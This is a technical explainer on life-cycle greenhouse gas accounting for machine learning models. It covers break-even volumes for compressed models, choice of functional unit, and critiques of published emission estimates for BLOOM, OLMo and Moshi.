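# Life-cycle emissions accounting for machine learning models: functional units, one-time costs and break-even volumes

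## What a life-cycle account of a model adds up

Life-cycle emissions accounting for a machine learning model adds up the greenhouse gas emissions that result from making and using the model. The method comes from life-cycle assessment (LCA), a standardised procedure for totalling a product's environmental impacts from raw material extraction to disposal. Results are reported in kilograms or tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect.

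Most of these models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train a model by running a very large calculation over example text and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions are good. Inference, or serving, is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer trains a given model once or a few times, but every request needs inference, and there can be very many requests. Google's systems were processing about 103 trillion tokens a day by May 2026, according to public figures used in *BIRDS* (Shi and Ding, 2026) to estimate the biodiversity impact of serving.

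Because inference is repeated, developers try to reduce the computing it needs, and three compression methods are common. Distillation trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Quantisation stores and computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. Pruning removes weights, layers or other parts of a model. All three require some computing up front, so they lower emissions overall only if the later savings exceed the emissions from compressing the model.

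### A fixed part and a part that grows with use

The arithmetic rests on one equation:

total emissions = one-time emissions + served volume × per-request emissions

One-time emissions cover experiments, training and any compression. Served volume is the number of requests or tokens the model handles during the study period, and per-request emissions are the extra emissions from serving one more of them. Total emissions plotted against served volume form a straight line, with one-time emissions as the intercept and per-request emissions as the slope.

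Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, use the equation in this form to compare machine translation systems. The distilled students' total emissions start higher than the teacher's, because they include distillation as well as the teacher's training, but they grow more slowly with use. The lines for teacher and student cross at the break-even volume. Attieh and colleagues treat the straight line as an approximation. It holds only for one way of serving, because batching (processing several requests together on one processor) changes the slope for both teacher and student.

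*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier version. It adds the electricity for training to the number of queries times the electricity per query, then multiplies the sum by the data centre's emissions per kilowatt-hour. This leaves out the manufacture of the hardware. It also uses one emissions factor for both training and serving, although, as Patterson and colleagues point out, an operator can confine training to a few data centres with clean power, while serving has to happen near users around the world. It is safer to convert each job to CO2e separately and add up the results.

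### From one computing job to CO2e

The conversion has an operational part and an embodied part:

CO2e of a job = electricity × PUE × grid carbon intensity + manufacturing emissions × (hours of the job ÷ active hours in the hardware's life)

Operational emissions come from the electricity that computing and cooling use. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so at a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other overheads add 50% to the equipment's use. Patterson and colleagues give 1.59 as the US average for 2020 and 1.11 for a Google data centre in Iowa. Grid carbon intensity is the CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity supplied. It varies more than PUE does. The US average was 429 grams in 2020, while training the language model BLOOM in France used electricity at 57 grams.

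Embodied emissions come from manufacturing the hardware, and a life-cycle account assigns them to each job in proportion to the share of the hardware's life it uses. Some definitions, such as Shi and Ding's, also include transport and disposal. Attieh and colleagues leave out disposal because there is little data on it. They measure the hardware's life in active hours, multiplying its total lifetime by the fraction of time it spends working. Using calendar hours would leave the manufacturing emissions for a server's idle time unassigned to any job.

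To illustrate the conversion with invented numbers, suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 hours on one server that draws 4 kilowatts.

- Electricity: 1,000 hours × 4 kW = 4,000 kWh.
- With a PUE of 1.25, the data centre uses 5,000 kWh.
- At 0.4 kg per kWh, operational emissions are 2,000 kg.
- Manufacturing the server emitted 3,000 kg. It lasts 40,000 hours and works for half of them, so the job takes 1,000 of 20,000 active hours, or 5%. Embodied emissions are 150 kg.

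Training therefore accounts for 2,150 kg. Now let the same server answer requests at 10 million tokens an hour, with the same power draw. An hour of serving emits 2 kg through electricity and 0.15 kg through manufacturing, which comes to 0.215 kg per million tokens. The total then depends on how much the model serves:

| Tokens served | Training | Serving | Total | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
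| 1 billion | 2,150 kg | 215 kg | 2,365 kg | 91% |
| 10 billion | 2,150 kg | 2,150 kg | 4,300 kg | 50% |
| 100 billion | 2,150 kg | 21,500 kg | 23,650 kg | 9% |

The grid also affects the share of emissions that comes from manufacturing the hardware. On the French electricity used for BLOOM, the same training job would emit 285 kg from electricity, and the unchanged 150 kg from manufacturing would rise from 7% of the job's emissions to about a third. Omitting hardware therefore understates the total by a much larger proportion on a clean grid than on a dirty one.

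### The four stages and the choices in each

ISO 14040 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2006) divides a life-cycle assessment (LCA) into goal and scope definition, inventory analysis, impact assessment and interpretation. ISO confirmed in 2022 that the standard was still current. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* what these stages involve for a machine learning model.

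In goal and scope definition, the modeller states the study's purpose, picks a functional unit (the quantified service used to compare systems) and sets the system boundary (the activities and equipment whose emissions count). Boundaries differ considerably between studies. Attieh and colleagues count training, distillation and inference in the data centre but exclude users' devices, network transfer and data collection. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, covers operational and embodied emissions from research, development and training, but not deployment. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) is narrower still, covering only pre-training. Each boundary may suit its study's purpose, but the resulting totals are not directly comparable.

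In inventory analysis, the modeller collects quantities such as hours, kilowatt-hours, numbers of processors and tokens served, and has to decide what to measure and how to fill the gaps. Fernandez and colleagues note that many reports cover only the electricity used by the graphics processors (GPUs), or use the processor's rated maximum power instead of measuring it. They accept representative averages where a company has disclosed nothing. This is reasonable for a first estimate, though an average may be far from the figure for the system in question.

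Impact assessment turns these quantities into environmental effects. The modeller must choose which effects to include, and the choice can change the ranking of options. Shi and Ding found that the best region for serving a model by biodiversity impact was not the best by carbon or water. Even an account limited to greenhouse gases requires choosing an emission factor for electricity. A location-based factor describes the local grid, while a market-based factor also credits the clean power that the operator has bought. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), a study of Google's own AI chips, calculates the market-based factor by subtracting the effect of those purchases from the location-based figure. Patterson and colleagues put the grid at Google's Iowa site at 0.478 kg per kWh in December 2020, and at 0.080 kg after deducting clean power that Google had bought on the same grid in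 the same hours. The choice of factor can therefore change a job's reported emissions about sixfold for the same electricity use.

Interpretation means finding the parts of the life cycle that contribute most to the result, checking that the data are complete and consistent, and testing how far the conclusions depend on uncertain inputs. For a model, the most uncertain input is often the number of inferences it serves. In a case study of the open language model OLMo 2 7B, Fernandez and colleagues found that how long the model stayed in use strongly affected emissions per inference until it had served at least tens of billions of inferences.

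### From training estimates to whole life cycles

Early work looked at training. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) ran several language models for up to a day each, sampled the power draw, and took the full training times from the original papers. They then applied a PUE of 1.58 and the average US grid factor. They estimated that training a large Transformer, the design behind most current language models, once emitted 192 pounds of CO2e (87 kg). Their highest estimate, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), was for a neural architecture search, an automated trial of thousands of model designs that Google researchers had carried out to find a better Transformer. That is about five times the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel.

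Patterson and colleagues, whose team included the people who had run that search, put its actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than Strubell and colleagues had estimated. Most of the gap arose because Strubell and colleagues had mistakenly assumed that the search trained full-size models, when it had used a smaller model and smaller batches of data. That error alone made their estimate 18.7 times too high for an average US data centre. Google's more efficient chips and lower PUE account for the remaining factor of about five.

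The number 88 applies only to this search. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies that buy AI services, wrongly presents it as a finding about model training in general and wrongly attributes it to Google's hardware, data centres and electricity. For an ordinary training run of the large Transformer on the same type of GPU in an average US data centre, Patterson and colleagues report higher emissions than Strubell and colleagues did, 136 kg against 87 kg, because they measured a higher power draw.

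The episode also includes an early example of one-time emissions that led to larger savings. Google later used the design from the search in a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved 48.5 tonnes in Meena's training alone, about fifteen times what the search had emitted. Attention has since moved to inference. Google has published figures for its Gemini assistant, and outside researchers have estimated how much electricity many other models use per prompt.

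### Why one stage alone misleads

A comparison based only on training counts the extra energy developers use to make a model more efficient to run, but not the energy this saves. Patterson and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which training takes 10% of a model's energy and serving takes 90%. If doubling the training energy cuts serving energy by 20%, the total falls from 100 units to 20 + 72 = 92, a saving of 8%.

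Counting only inference is the opposite mistake, because it leaves out the emissions from producing the model. A distilled student will then nearly always appear to emit less than its teacher, since it is smaller. A little-used model will also appear to emit less than it does. In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (2026), Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues at Amazon calculated training's share of the emissions per request for a frontier model that took about 45,000 megawatt-hours to train. Counting only the final training run, the share is 94% at 10 million requests a day and 2% at 10 billion. Including the experiments that preceded that run, it is 99% and 8%.

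One stage may dominate a particular model's emissions so clearly that the other can be ignored, but a modeller cannot know this without estimating both, though a rough estimate will usually do. Fernandez and colleagues cite reports that inference takes 70% of the power Meta uses for AI and 60% of Google's, whereas training and experiments dominate for academic researchers, who rarely serve their models at scale.

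### Reporting and deciding

People draw up these accounts either to report what a model has emitted and who is responsible for it, or to find out what a decision will change. The right figure for one purpose can be wrong for the other. LCA practitioners call the first method attributional and the second consequential. According to GHG Institute's *Allocational and Consequential* (2025), the two have different boundaries. An attributional (or allocational) account covers the sources its subject is responsible for, while a consequential account extends to whatever processes the decision alters. The concern behind the consequential approach goes back at least to 1993. *Coupling attributional and consequential LCA* reports that the researcher Bo Weidema objected that year that published guidance neglected the role of markets.

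The round-number example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a model will serve 10 billion tokens in its life, and its operator is deciding whether to serve 1 billion of them. A report would assign those 1 billion tokens 215 kg for serving and another 215 kg for a tenth of the training emissions, or 430 kg in all. For the decision, serving them would add only the 200 kg from electricity, because the training is over and the server already exists.

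Bashir and colleagues make the same distinction for hardware. They include manufacturing emissions in a report but treat them as sunk when an operator decides where to run a job, because running it elsewhere cannot undo them. The argument is sound for scheduling on existing machines, but weaker for a company whose growing traffic will lead it to buy more servers, because the emissions from making those servers have not yet occurred.

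*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* and *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026), two recent methods for companies that buy AI services, both report training emissions on a separate line rather than including them in the figure per token.

The right electricity factor also depends on the purpose. An average grid factor divides existing emissions among everyone who uses the grid, which suits reporting. A decision that adds lasting demand calls for something closer to a long-run marginal factor, which reflects emissions from the power plants that companies build, or don't build, because demand has changed. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* says such factors are arguably better in theory for large and growing loads, but that few people use them and the methods are disputed. It recommends publishing location-based and market-based figures, with a long-run marginal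 figure optional.

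## Choosing the unit in which emissions are compared

Published figures give emissions per request, per token or per some other functional unit, and switching between two reasonable units can reverse which of two models has lower emissions.

### What ISO 14044 requires

The detailed rules are in ISO 14044, the companion standard to ISO 14040. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards and Quality's *Environmental management* (2025), a draft national standard with identical text, defines a functional unit as the "quantified performance of a product system for use as a reference unit". The modeller first states what the system does, then chooses a unit that is clearly defined, measurable and consistent with the goal of the study. The modeller then works out the reference flow, the amount of product needed to deliver one functional unit.

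ISO's *Environmental management* (2012), a technical report of worked examples, illustrates this with wall paint. The functional unit is colouring 20 square metres of a given type of wall, with 98% opacity, for five years. Paint A covers 8.7 square metres per litre, so its reference flow is 2.3 litres, compared with 1.9 litres for paint B and 1.7 for paint C. Comparing the paints per litre would leave out these differences.

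Comparing language models per token is like comparing paints per litre rather than per square metre of wall painted, because two models may need very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. ISO allows a functional unit to be a quantity of product, so a token-based unit is permitted, but it works only if a token from one model is about as useful to the user as a token from the other.

ISO 14044 requires compared systems to have the same functional unit and equivalent performance, system boundaries, data quality and allocation, and the modeller must report any differences. Bashir and colleagues take this to mean that the systems must deliver the same function to the same quality standard. The clause gives no tolerance, so the modeller must decide how much worse a compressed model can perform and still count as equivalent.

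Compressed models often also do fewer things. A general language model can translate, summarise and write code, while a student model distilled for translation only translates. Under ISO 14044, the modeller can either explain and document the missing functions or add whatever other system would supply them to the student's side of the comparison. Adding the other system is more realistic if users will still need the large model for everything else. The standard also requires a critical review by interested parties for any public claim that one product is better than a competitor's.

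The right unit depends on who is making the comparison. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a developer might use a set of trained models for a language task as the unit, while a downstream user might use a processed batch of queries. They add that the energy figures published by OpenAI and Google are hard to compare because their workloads are unclear.

### The candidate units

Bashir and colleagues assess five units for spreading a model's training emissions over its use:

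| Unit | Easy to measure? | Tracks computing used? | Works for images and audio? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Requests differ 6 to 25-fold in complexity |
| Output token | Yes | Moderately | No | Short outputs that need a lot of reasoning |
| Input and output tokens | Yes | Modestly to strongly | No | The same, and input adds noise |
| Device-second | Moderately | Strongly | Yes | Means little to users; hard to forecast |
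| Value added | No | Varies | Yes | Subjective, so not comparable |

**Requests.** Serving systems already count requests for billing, but a request can be almost any size. A one-token classification and a 4,000-token conversation each count as one. If half of a model's requests use one unit of energy and the other half use six, the average of 3.5 units is 3.5 times the true figure for the short requests and 42% below it for the long ones. Request sizes vary even more with agents, which work through a task in many steps. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, one request to an agent can trigger anywhere from 5 to more than 50 model calls.

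Bashir and colleagues first give a sixfold spread within a single model and more than 25-fold across types of task. Later they treat the whole 6 to 25-fold range as variation within one model and one task. They multiply it by five for the choice of boundary and by two for the model's lifetime, and conclude that two defensible reports on the same model could differ by more than two orders of magnitude. With the within-model figure of six, the product is 60, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

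**Output tokens** follow computing more closely, and providers already bill by them. Bashir and colleagues object that a 50-token step of reasoning can use more resources than a simple 500-token reply, but they give no measurement, and there is some evidence against this. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues of a model's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Switching the mode on produced 21 to 75% more tokens per problem, while energy per token hardly changed. This suggests that most of the extra energy used for reasoning comes from the extra tokens, and that an output-token count will capture it if the count includes reasoning that users never see.

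**Input and output tokens.** A figure per output token does not account for the work of processing the prompt, and a figure per total token does not show how many tokens were input and how many were output. Output tokens take more energy each because a model generates them one after another, whereas it processes input tokens in parallel. For large cloud operators, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes default values of 0.32 watt-hours per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 per 1,000 output tokens. On those values, 900 input and 100 output tokens take 0.38 watt-hours, while 100 input and 900 output tokens take 0.90, more than twice as much for the same total. The framework therefore recommends reporting input and output tokens separately.

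Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can have different token counts in two models. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes this as a smaller problem than the uncertainty about training emissions or the electricity grid.

**Device-seconds.** A device-second is one second of computing time on whatever processor serves the request. This unit tracks resource use most closely, so it is a fair basis for dividing one model's training emissions among its requests. Bashir and colleagues also recommend it for comparisons between organisations, but it suits that purpose less well because it measures the resource consumed, whereas under ISO 14044 the unit should measure the service delivered. Suppose one model needs one second on a processor to summarise an article and another needs three seconds on the same processor at the same power. Their emissions per device-second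 are identical, although the second model emits three times as much per summary. A second on an old processor is also a different amount of computing from a second on a new one.

Emissions can be compared per unit of money spent or value created. Spending data are easy to get, but prices do not follow electricity use. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* considers a hypothetical company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Multiplying that spending by an average factor of 0.134 kg per dollar for data processing and hosting gives 13.4 tonnes. Estimates from the company's token counts give 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes, and estimates from provider data give 3.2 to 4.5. The spending figure is too high because the model's price is high relative to its electricity use. A spending figure could also be too low if a provider subsidised its prices. Bashir and colleagues note that a value-based unit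 is also circular, since a model would appear to emit less if its owner deployed it more profitably. They consider such units useful inside a company but unsuitable for disclosure.

Bashir and colleagues classify completed tasks as value-based units. That seems too harsh when someone can check the result, for example by confirming that a database query returned the right table. The usefulness of a chatbot's advice, however, is often a matter of opinion.

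### When served volume reverses the ranking

A per-token comparison can pick the wrong model even when every token is equally good. Suppose a large model emits 0.3 kg per million tokens served. A compressed version emits 0.1 kg, but making it emitted an extra 50 kg. Per token served, the compressed model looks three times better at any volume. The totals are different:

| Tokens served | Large model | Compressed model |
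|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 30 kg | 10 + 50 = 60 kg |
| 1,000 million | 300 kg | 100 + 50 = 150 kg |

The developer needs the large model in both cases, to serve requests or to compress, so its training emissions would add the same amount to both columns. A per-token figure that includes the extra 50 kg can't be interpreted without the volume, because the compressed model then emits 0.6 kg per million tokens at the lower volume and 0.15 kg at the higher one.

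Attieh and colleagues make volume part of the functional unit. They ask what impacts result from producing a machine translation system that serves X requests, or X output tokens, over one year at a specified quality level. Because the unit covers producing the system, it must include the one-time emissions, and X determines how much use is counted alongside them. The quality level excludes a student model that emits little but translates badly.

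A developer could skip the teacher and train a model of the student's size directly on example translations. This model would have the same design as the distilled one and emit the same amount per token, so no amount of use would offset the extra emissions of distillation. Distilling makes sense only if the directly trained model falls short of the required quality, so Attieh and colleagues advise developers to train that model first.

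Tokens are a reasonable measure of volume here because the source text largely fixes the length of a translation, and Attieh and colleagues used the same tokenisation for all the models in their main experiments. Quality is harder to measure. They scored translations with COMET, an automatic measure that, as they acknowledge, misses some things that matter, including consistent terminology and invented content. The volume X is a forecast, and they suggest settling it before choosing a method and keeping the teacher if X is low. What counted as low varied enormously in their measurements, depending on how they batched requests.

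### When verbosity reverses the ranking

Outside translation, two models can answer the same question at very different lengths. Suppose the large model above uses 300 tokens per answer and the compressed one uses 1,200. For a million answers, the large model then emits 90 kg and the compressed one 120 kg, even though the compressed model emits a third as much per token. Because the compressed model emits more per answer, no amount of use will offset the 50 kg.

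Errors matter in the same way. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of services that run language models, uses this formula:

energy per correct answer = energy per token × tokens per answer ÷ accuracy

If the large model is right 90% of the time and the compressed one 80%, emissions per million correct answers are 100 kg for the large model and 150 kg for the compressed one. The formula counts the energy wasted on a wrong answer but not any harm the answer does. The formula is sound, but the paper's illustrative energy figure looks like a unit error. The figure is roughly 0.1 to 1 watt-hour per output token on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, which is 100 to 1,000 times the default value in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*.

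This reversal also happens in practice. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* ran one model at different precisions as an agent that had to summarise sales by customer segment with a database query. In ten verified completions at each precision on a million-row table, the 4-bit version used less energy per output token than the 8-bit version but more per completed task. A per-task measurement also includes the energy used by the agent's tools and while the agent waits, which a per-token figure leaves out.

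For agents, the length of the task also matters. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) argues that the functional unit should be one successfully completed task. In its example, a small model uses a tenth of the energy of a large one per call, but about a quarter per completed task. On a task of 60 steps, the large model uses less energy.

A small model that uses less energy per call than a large one can use more per completed task. Suppose the small model uses a tenth of the energy per call and gets each step right 95% of the time, against 99.5% for the large model. Suppose also that every attempt runs to the end, and that one mistake means repeating the whole task. Over 10 steps, the small model completes 60% of its attempts and the large one 95%, so the small model still uses about a sixth of the energy per completed task. Over 60 steps, the small model completes under 5% of its attempts.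 It then needs about 22 attempts per success, against 1.4 for the large model, and uses more energy per completed task. With these numbers, the ranking changes at about 50 steps.

The calculation assumes that each attempt runs to the end and that the only consequence of a failure is another attempt. An agent that detects an error early and stops emits less. If an agent wrongly deletes a file or sends an email, it may not be able to try again, and *When Is Smaller Greener?* treats irreversible actions as a separate question.

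### FUEL: counting only the tokens that pass

Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving*, keep the token as the unit but attach conditions to it. In their framework, FUEL, a token counts only if it meets limits on quality and speed at a stated rate of requests:

emissions per functional unit = emissions from all tokens ÷ number of tokens that pass

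The numerator includes emissions from tokens that fail, so a lower pass rate raises the emissions per passing token. If a small model emits 0.2 kg per million tokens and 40% of them pass, it emits 0.5 kg per million passing tokens. A larger model that emits 0.3 kg per million tokens, with 90% passing, emits 0.33 kg per million passing tokens.

The speed limits are one second to the first token and 200 milliseconds for each later one, which is roughly the pace at which people read. To measure quality, Wu and colleagues use a reward model, which is trained to score answers the way people would. It scores the whole response, so all the tokens pass or fail together.

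They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion. Each ran on a single H100, at between 1 and 20 requests a second, and the main task was summarising news articles. Without the conditions, the smaller models always emitted less per token. With them, the result depended on the quality limit and the request rate:

- At one request a second and a very low quality limit (a score of −5), the smaller Qwen models still emitted less.
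- Once the limit rose above 5, the 7-billion model emitted the most. At 15 it emitted over 1.8 times as much as the 32-billion model.
- At one to four requests a second with a high limit, the 32-billion model emitted up to 49% less than the next best size.
- Above four requests a second, the 32-billion model could not keep up with the speed limits, and the 14-billion model became the best choice where quality mattered.
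- With a quality limit of 0, the 7-billion model was always best.

Larger models therefore did better when the quality limit was strict and traffic was light. How strict a limit is depends on the task. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 11.1 on the news summaries, so a limit of 15 excluded much of its output. On a set of programming problems, all three Qwen models averaged about 27 to 29, and the 7-billion model was the best choice in almost all conditions. The 14-billion model saved just 1 to 2%, and only at one request a second. The two Llama models differed much more in quality on those problems, and the larger one emitted less even at a limit of −15. A modeller could get either ranking by changing the limit, so a FUEL result needs a limit justified by what users need.

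Wu and colleagues also compared the H100 server with one that uses the L40, a GPU released a year earlier, running the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and both Llama models. The L40 server emitted less at low request rates, and the H100 server emitted less at high ones. They attribute the L40 server's advantage to its lower embodied emissions, which they estimate at 26.6 kg for the GPU and 10.0 kg for the main processor, compared with 29.9 kg and 42.8 kg for the H100 server.

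Their numbers make that explanation doubtful. With memory counted at their rate of 65 grams per gigabyte, the two servers' manufacturing emissions differ by about 70 kg. Over a five-year life that is 1.6 grams an hour, as much as 3 watts of extra power would emit on the grid they assume (518 grams per kWh). The processors' rated power differs by 200 watts. Their estimate for the H100 may be low, since *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* uses NVIDIA's figure of 164 kg for a card of that class, but using the higher figure would add only about 6 watts. Lower electricity use at light load is a more likely reason for the L40's advantage. The measured ranking may well be right, but it does not show that keeping older hardware saves much in manufacturing emissions.

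FUEL solves the quality problem but not the other two. It covers only serving, so it leaves out the one-time emissions of making a model. It also still divides by tokens, so a model that writes twice as much to give an equally good answer is counted as delivering twice as many functional units.

### Putting volume, length and quality in one unit

A modeller can cover all three by counting acceptable answers over a period. Take as the functional unit 10 million acceptable news summaries in a year, and use the same large and compressed models as before, with these invented figures:

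| | Large model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of summaries that pass | 95% | 80% |
| Summaries needed | 10.5 million | 12.5 million |
| Tokens per summary | 200 | 300 |
| Tokens needed | 2,105 million | 3,750 million |
| Emissions from serving | 632 kg | 375 kg |
| Extra one-time emissions | 0 | 50 kg |
| Total | 632 kg | 425 kg |

The row for tokens needed gives the reference flow, the equivalent of litres of paint. The compressed model emits a third less in total, compared with two-thirds less per token. For 1 million summaries it would emit more, at 88 kg against 63 kg. The calculation assumes that someone can spot the summaries that fail, that a second try is as likely to pass as the first, and that checking uses no energy. If a large model does the checking, its emissions belong in the total.

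### Fair units are harder to forecast

Dividing training emissions over a model's lifetime use requires a forecast of how many units it will serve. According to Bashir and colleagues, a unit that closely tracks computing is fairer because it assigns more emissions to long, difficult requests, but its lifetime total is harder to predict. If the unit is a request, the developer has to forecast only the number of requests. If it is a token, the developer also has to forecast the average length of a request, which can change as people find new uses for the model. If it is a device-second, the developer has to predict the whole mix of easy and hard requests. Bashir and colleagues compare this with transport, where emissions per passenger-kilometre are fairer than emissions per vehicle-kilometre but require a forecast of how full the vehicles will be.

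Errors in forecasting the number of requests and their average length can add up. If a developer forecasts 20% too many requests, the training emissions assigned to each request are 17% too low. If the forecast of average length is also 20% too high, the training emissions assigned to each token are 31% too low. The errors may also cancel out, and a developer cannot tell in advance which will happen.

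Bashir and colleagues advise reporting emissions in two units. For text-only services, they recommend tokens as the main unit, because providers already log them and can forecast them from usage data. The second would be a compute-based unit, such as the device-second. They also advise stating how the provider measured each unit. They think token counts from the serving system and occasional samples of computing time are enough to start with.

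This advice is sensible for spreading training emissions over requests, but device-seconds add little when choosing between a model and its compressed version. Emissions per accepted answer would be a more useful second figure for that choice, published with the test that decides which answers are accepted. This is practical for translation, database queries and other work with a measurable result, but not yet for general use. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* considers emissions per completed task as a future unit but uses tokens because companies have no measure of output quality that an auditor could check.

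## Counting the one-time emissions of making a model

In the examples so far, a model's one-time emissions were a known number. For a real model, the number depends on which activities and power draws the developer counts, whether they include hardware manufacture, and which emission factor they use for electricity. Bashir and colleagues point out that product category rules settle such choices for many physical products, so that everyone who makes the same type of product follows the same rules. AI models have no such rules, so each developer decides.

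### BLOOM: four totals for one model

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion weights. A collaboration of more than a thousand researchers trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, published enough detail to show how the total grows as the boundary widens:

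| What the account includes | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the GPUs in the final training run | 24.7 t | 24.7 t |
| Idle power, network, storage and cooling | 14.6 t | 39.3 t |
| Manufacture of the servers and GPUs | 11.2 t | 50.5 t |
| The rest of the project | 73.3 t | 123.8 t |

The final run took 1,082,990 GPU-hours. Luccioni and colleagues multiplied this by the GPU's rated power of 400 watts to get 433,196 kWh, then multiplied that by emissions of 57 grams per kWh.

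With the servers off, the cluster's network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109, for a total of 200. The 91 kilowatts for infrastructure and idle servers added 14.6 tonnes of emissions over the training run.

This step probably counts some electricity twice, because a GPU's rated power already includes what it draws when idle, and the calculation adds idle power again. At the measured 200 kilowatts, 118 days of training would use about 568,000 kWh and emit 32 tonnes, compared with the 39.3 tonnes reported in the paper.

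Luccioni and colleagues assumed 2,500 kg of manufacturing emissions for each server and 150 kg for each GPU, and spread these emissions over six years at 85% use. They had no data for the exact server, so they used data for a similar one, and they left out network switches and cooling equipment.

Besides the final run, the collaboration trained smaller models, including one with 104 billion weights, and ran evaluations and data processing. The published arithmetic for the whole project looks wrong. The paper adds 73.3 tonnes to the final run's 50.5, which already includes hardware and idle power for that run. The 73.3 tonnes appears to be the whole project's hardware (35.9 tonnes) and idle power (37.4 tonnes). If so, it should be added to the 66.3 tonnes from electricity for active GPUs across the whole project, which makes about 140 tonnes. The paper's wording is ambiguous, so 140 is a reconstruction.

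### What BLOOM's 37% measures

Many authors cite BLOOM's final run as 37% of the project's emissions. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, calls this a share of "the overall emissions", and Bashir and colleagues apply it to the published total of 123.8 tonnes. The original calculation divides 24.69 tonnes by 66.29, so the share covers only electricity for active GPUs. When idle power and hardware are included for both the final run and the whole project, the run's share is 41% of the published total, or 36% of the reconstructed one. By GPU-hours it is 31%, the figure in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*. The differences are modest here, but shares from different studies are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

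### Experiments, failed runs and the research multiplier

Dividing a project's total by its final run gives what Bashir and colleagues call the R&D multiplier. A developer who knows only the final run's emissions can use a multiplier from a similar project to estimate the rest, but published multipliers differ enormously:

| Project | Final runs' share | Measured by | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
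| OLMo (2025) | 66% | Emissions from electricity | 1.5 |
| BLOOM | 37% | Emissions from active GPUs | 2.7 |
| Olmo 3 (2026) | 18% | GPU-hours | 5.6 |
| Moshi | Under 4% | GPU-hours | Over 25 |

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers OLMo, a series of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research lab. It reports emissions of 312 tonnes for final training runs, 159 for development and 22 for hardware. Final runs therefore account for about two-thirds of the emissions from electricity. Even this overstates their share, because the 312 tonnes include about 29 from models that the lab trained for internal experiments and never released. Bashir and colleagues misread the paper when they put final runs at about 50% of the total. The 50% is development emissions divided by final training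 emissions.

The French lab Kyutai used 3 million GPU-hours to develop the speech model Moshi, and the project emitted 319 tonnes. The lab's logs of 3,534 training runs, with its totals for Moshi's text-only language model, show where the computing went:

- Design and tuning took 71%.
- Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. The lab discarded 42% of the logged runs, but stopped most of those early.
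- Ablation studies (which remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes) and safety analyses took 11%, about three times as much as final training.

Cutting across all these categories, tests during training took 10% of the computing in the logged runs, which exclude the language model.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* gives three reasons why the final training run's share of Moshi's total is so low. Kyutai was a new lab, so the project could not draw on earlier work whose emissions were counted elsewhere. Few people had built a speech-to-speech model, so the researchers had to run more experiments at full scale. The study also counted experiments and debugging that other studies leave out.

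Moshi's own components provide good evidence for the second reason. Final training took 15.5% of the computing for its text-only language model, which has a standard design, but about 2.5% for its main speech model. The same lab built both on the same machines, although the records for the language model are less detailed.

Novelty can't be the whole explanation. Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's later series, has a standard design and an experienced team, yet its final runs took only 18% of GPU-hours. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, attribute this to the number of training stages. After pretraining on general text, a model now goes through several kinds of post-training, which teach it to follow instructions or to reason. Each stage needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of pretraining GPU-hours and more than 90% of GPU-hours in every later stage.

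Development's share of total compute doubled, from 41% in their 2025 study (680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours) to 82% in their 2026 study. The 2026 study understates the increase because it gives the earlier share as about half.

Bashir and colleagues suggest a multiplier of 2 to 3 for well-understood designs. Olmo 3's multiplier is above that range, and it rises further if the account includes synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. Producing this data emitted an estimated 675 tonnes, more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs. The estimate is rough because it can be reproduced only with the overhead and grid factor of the lab's data centre in Texas, while the data came from Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee.

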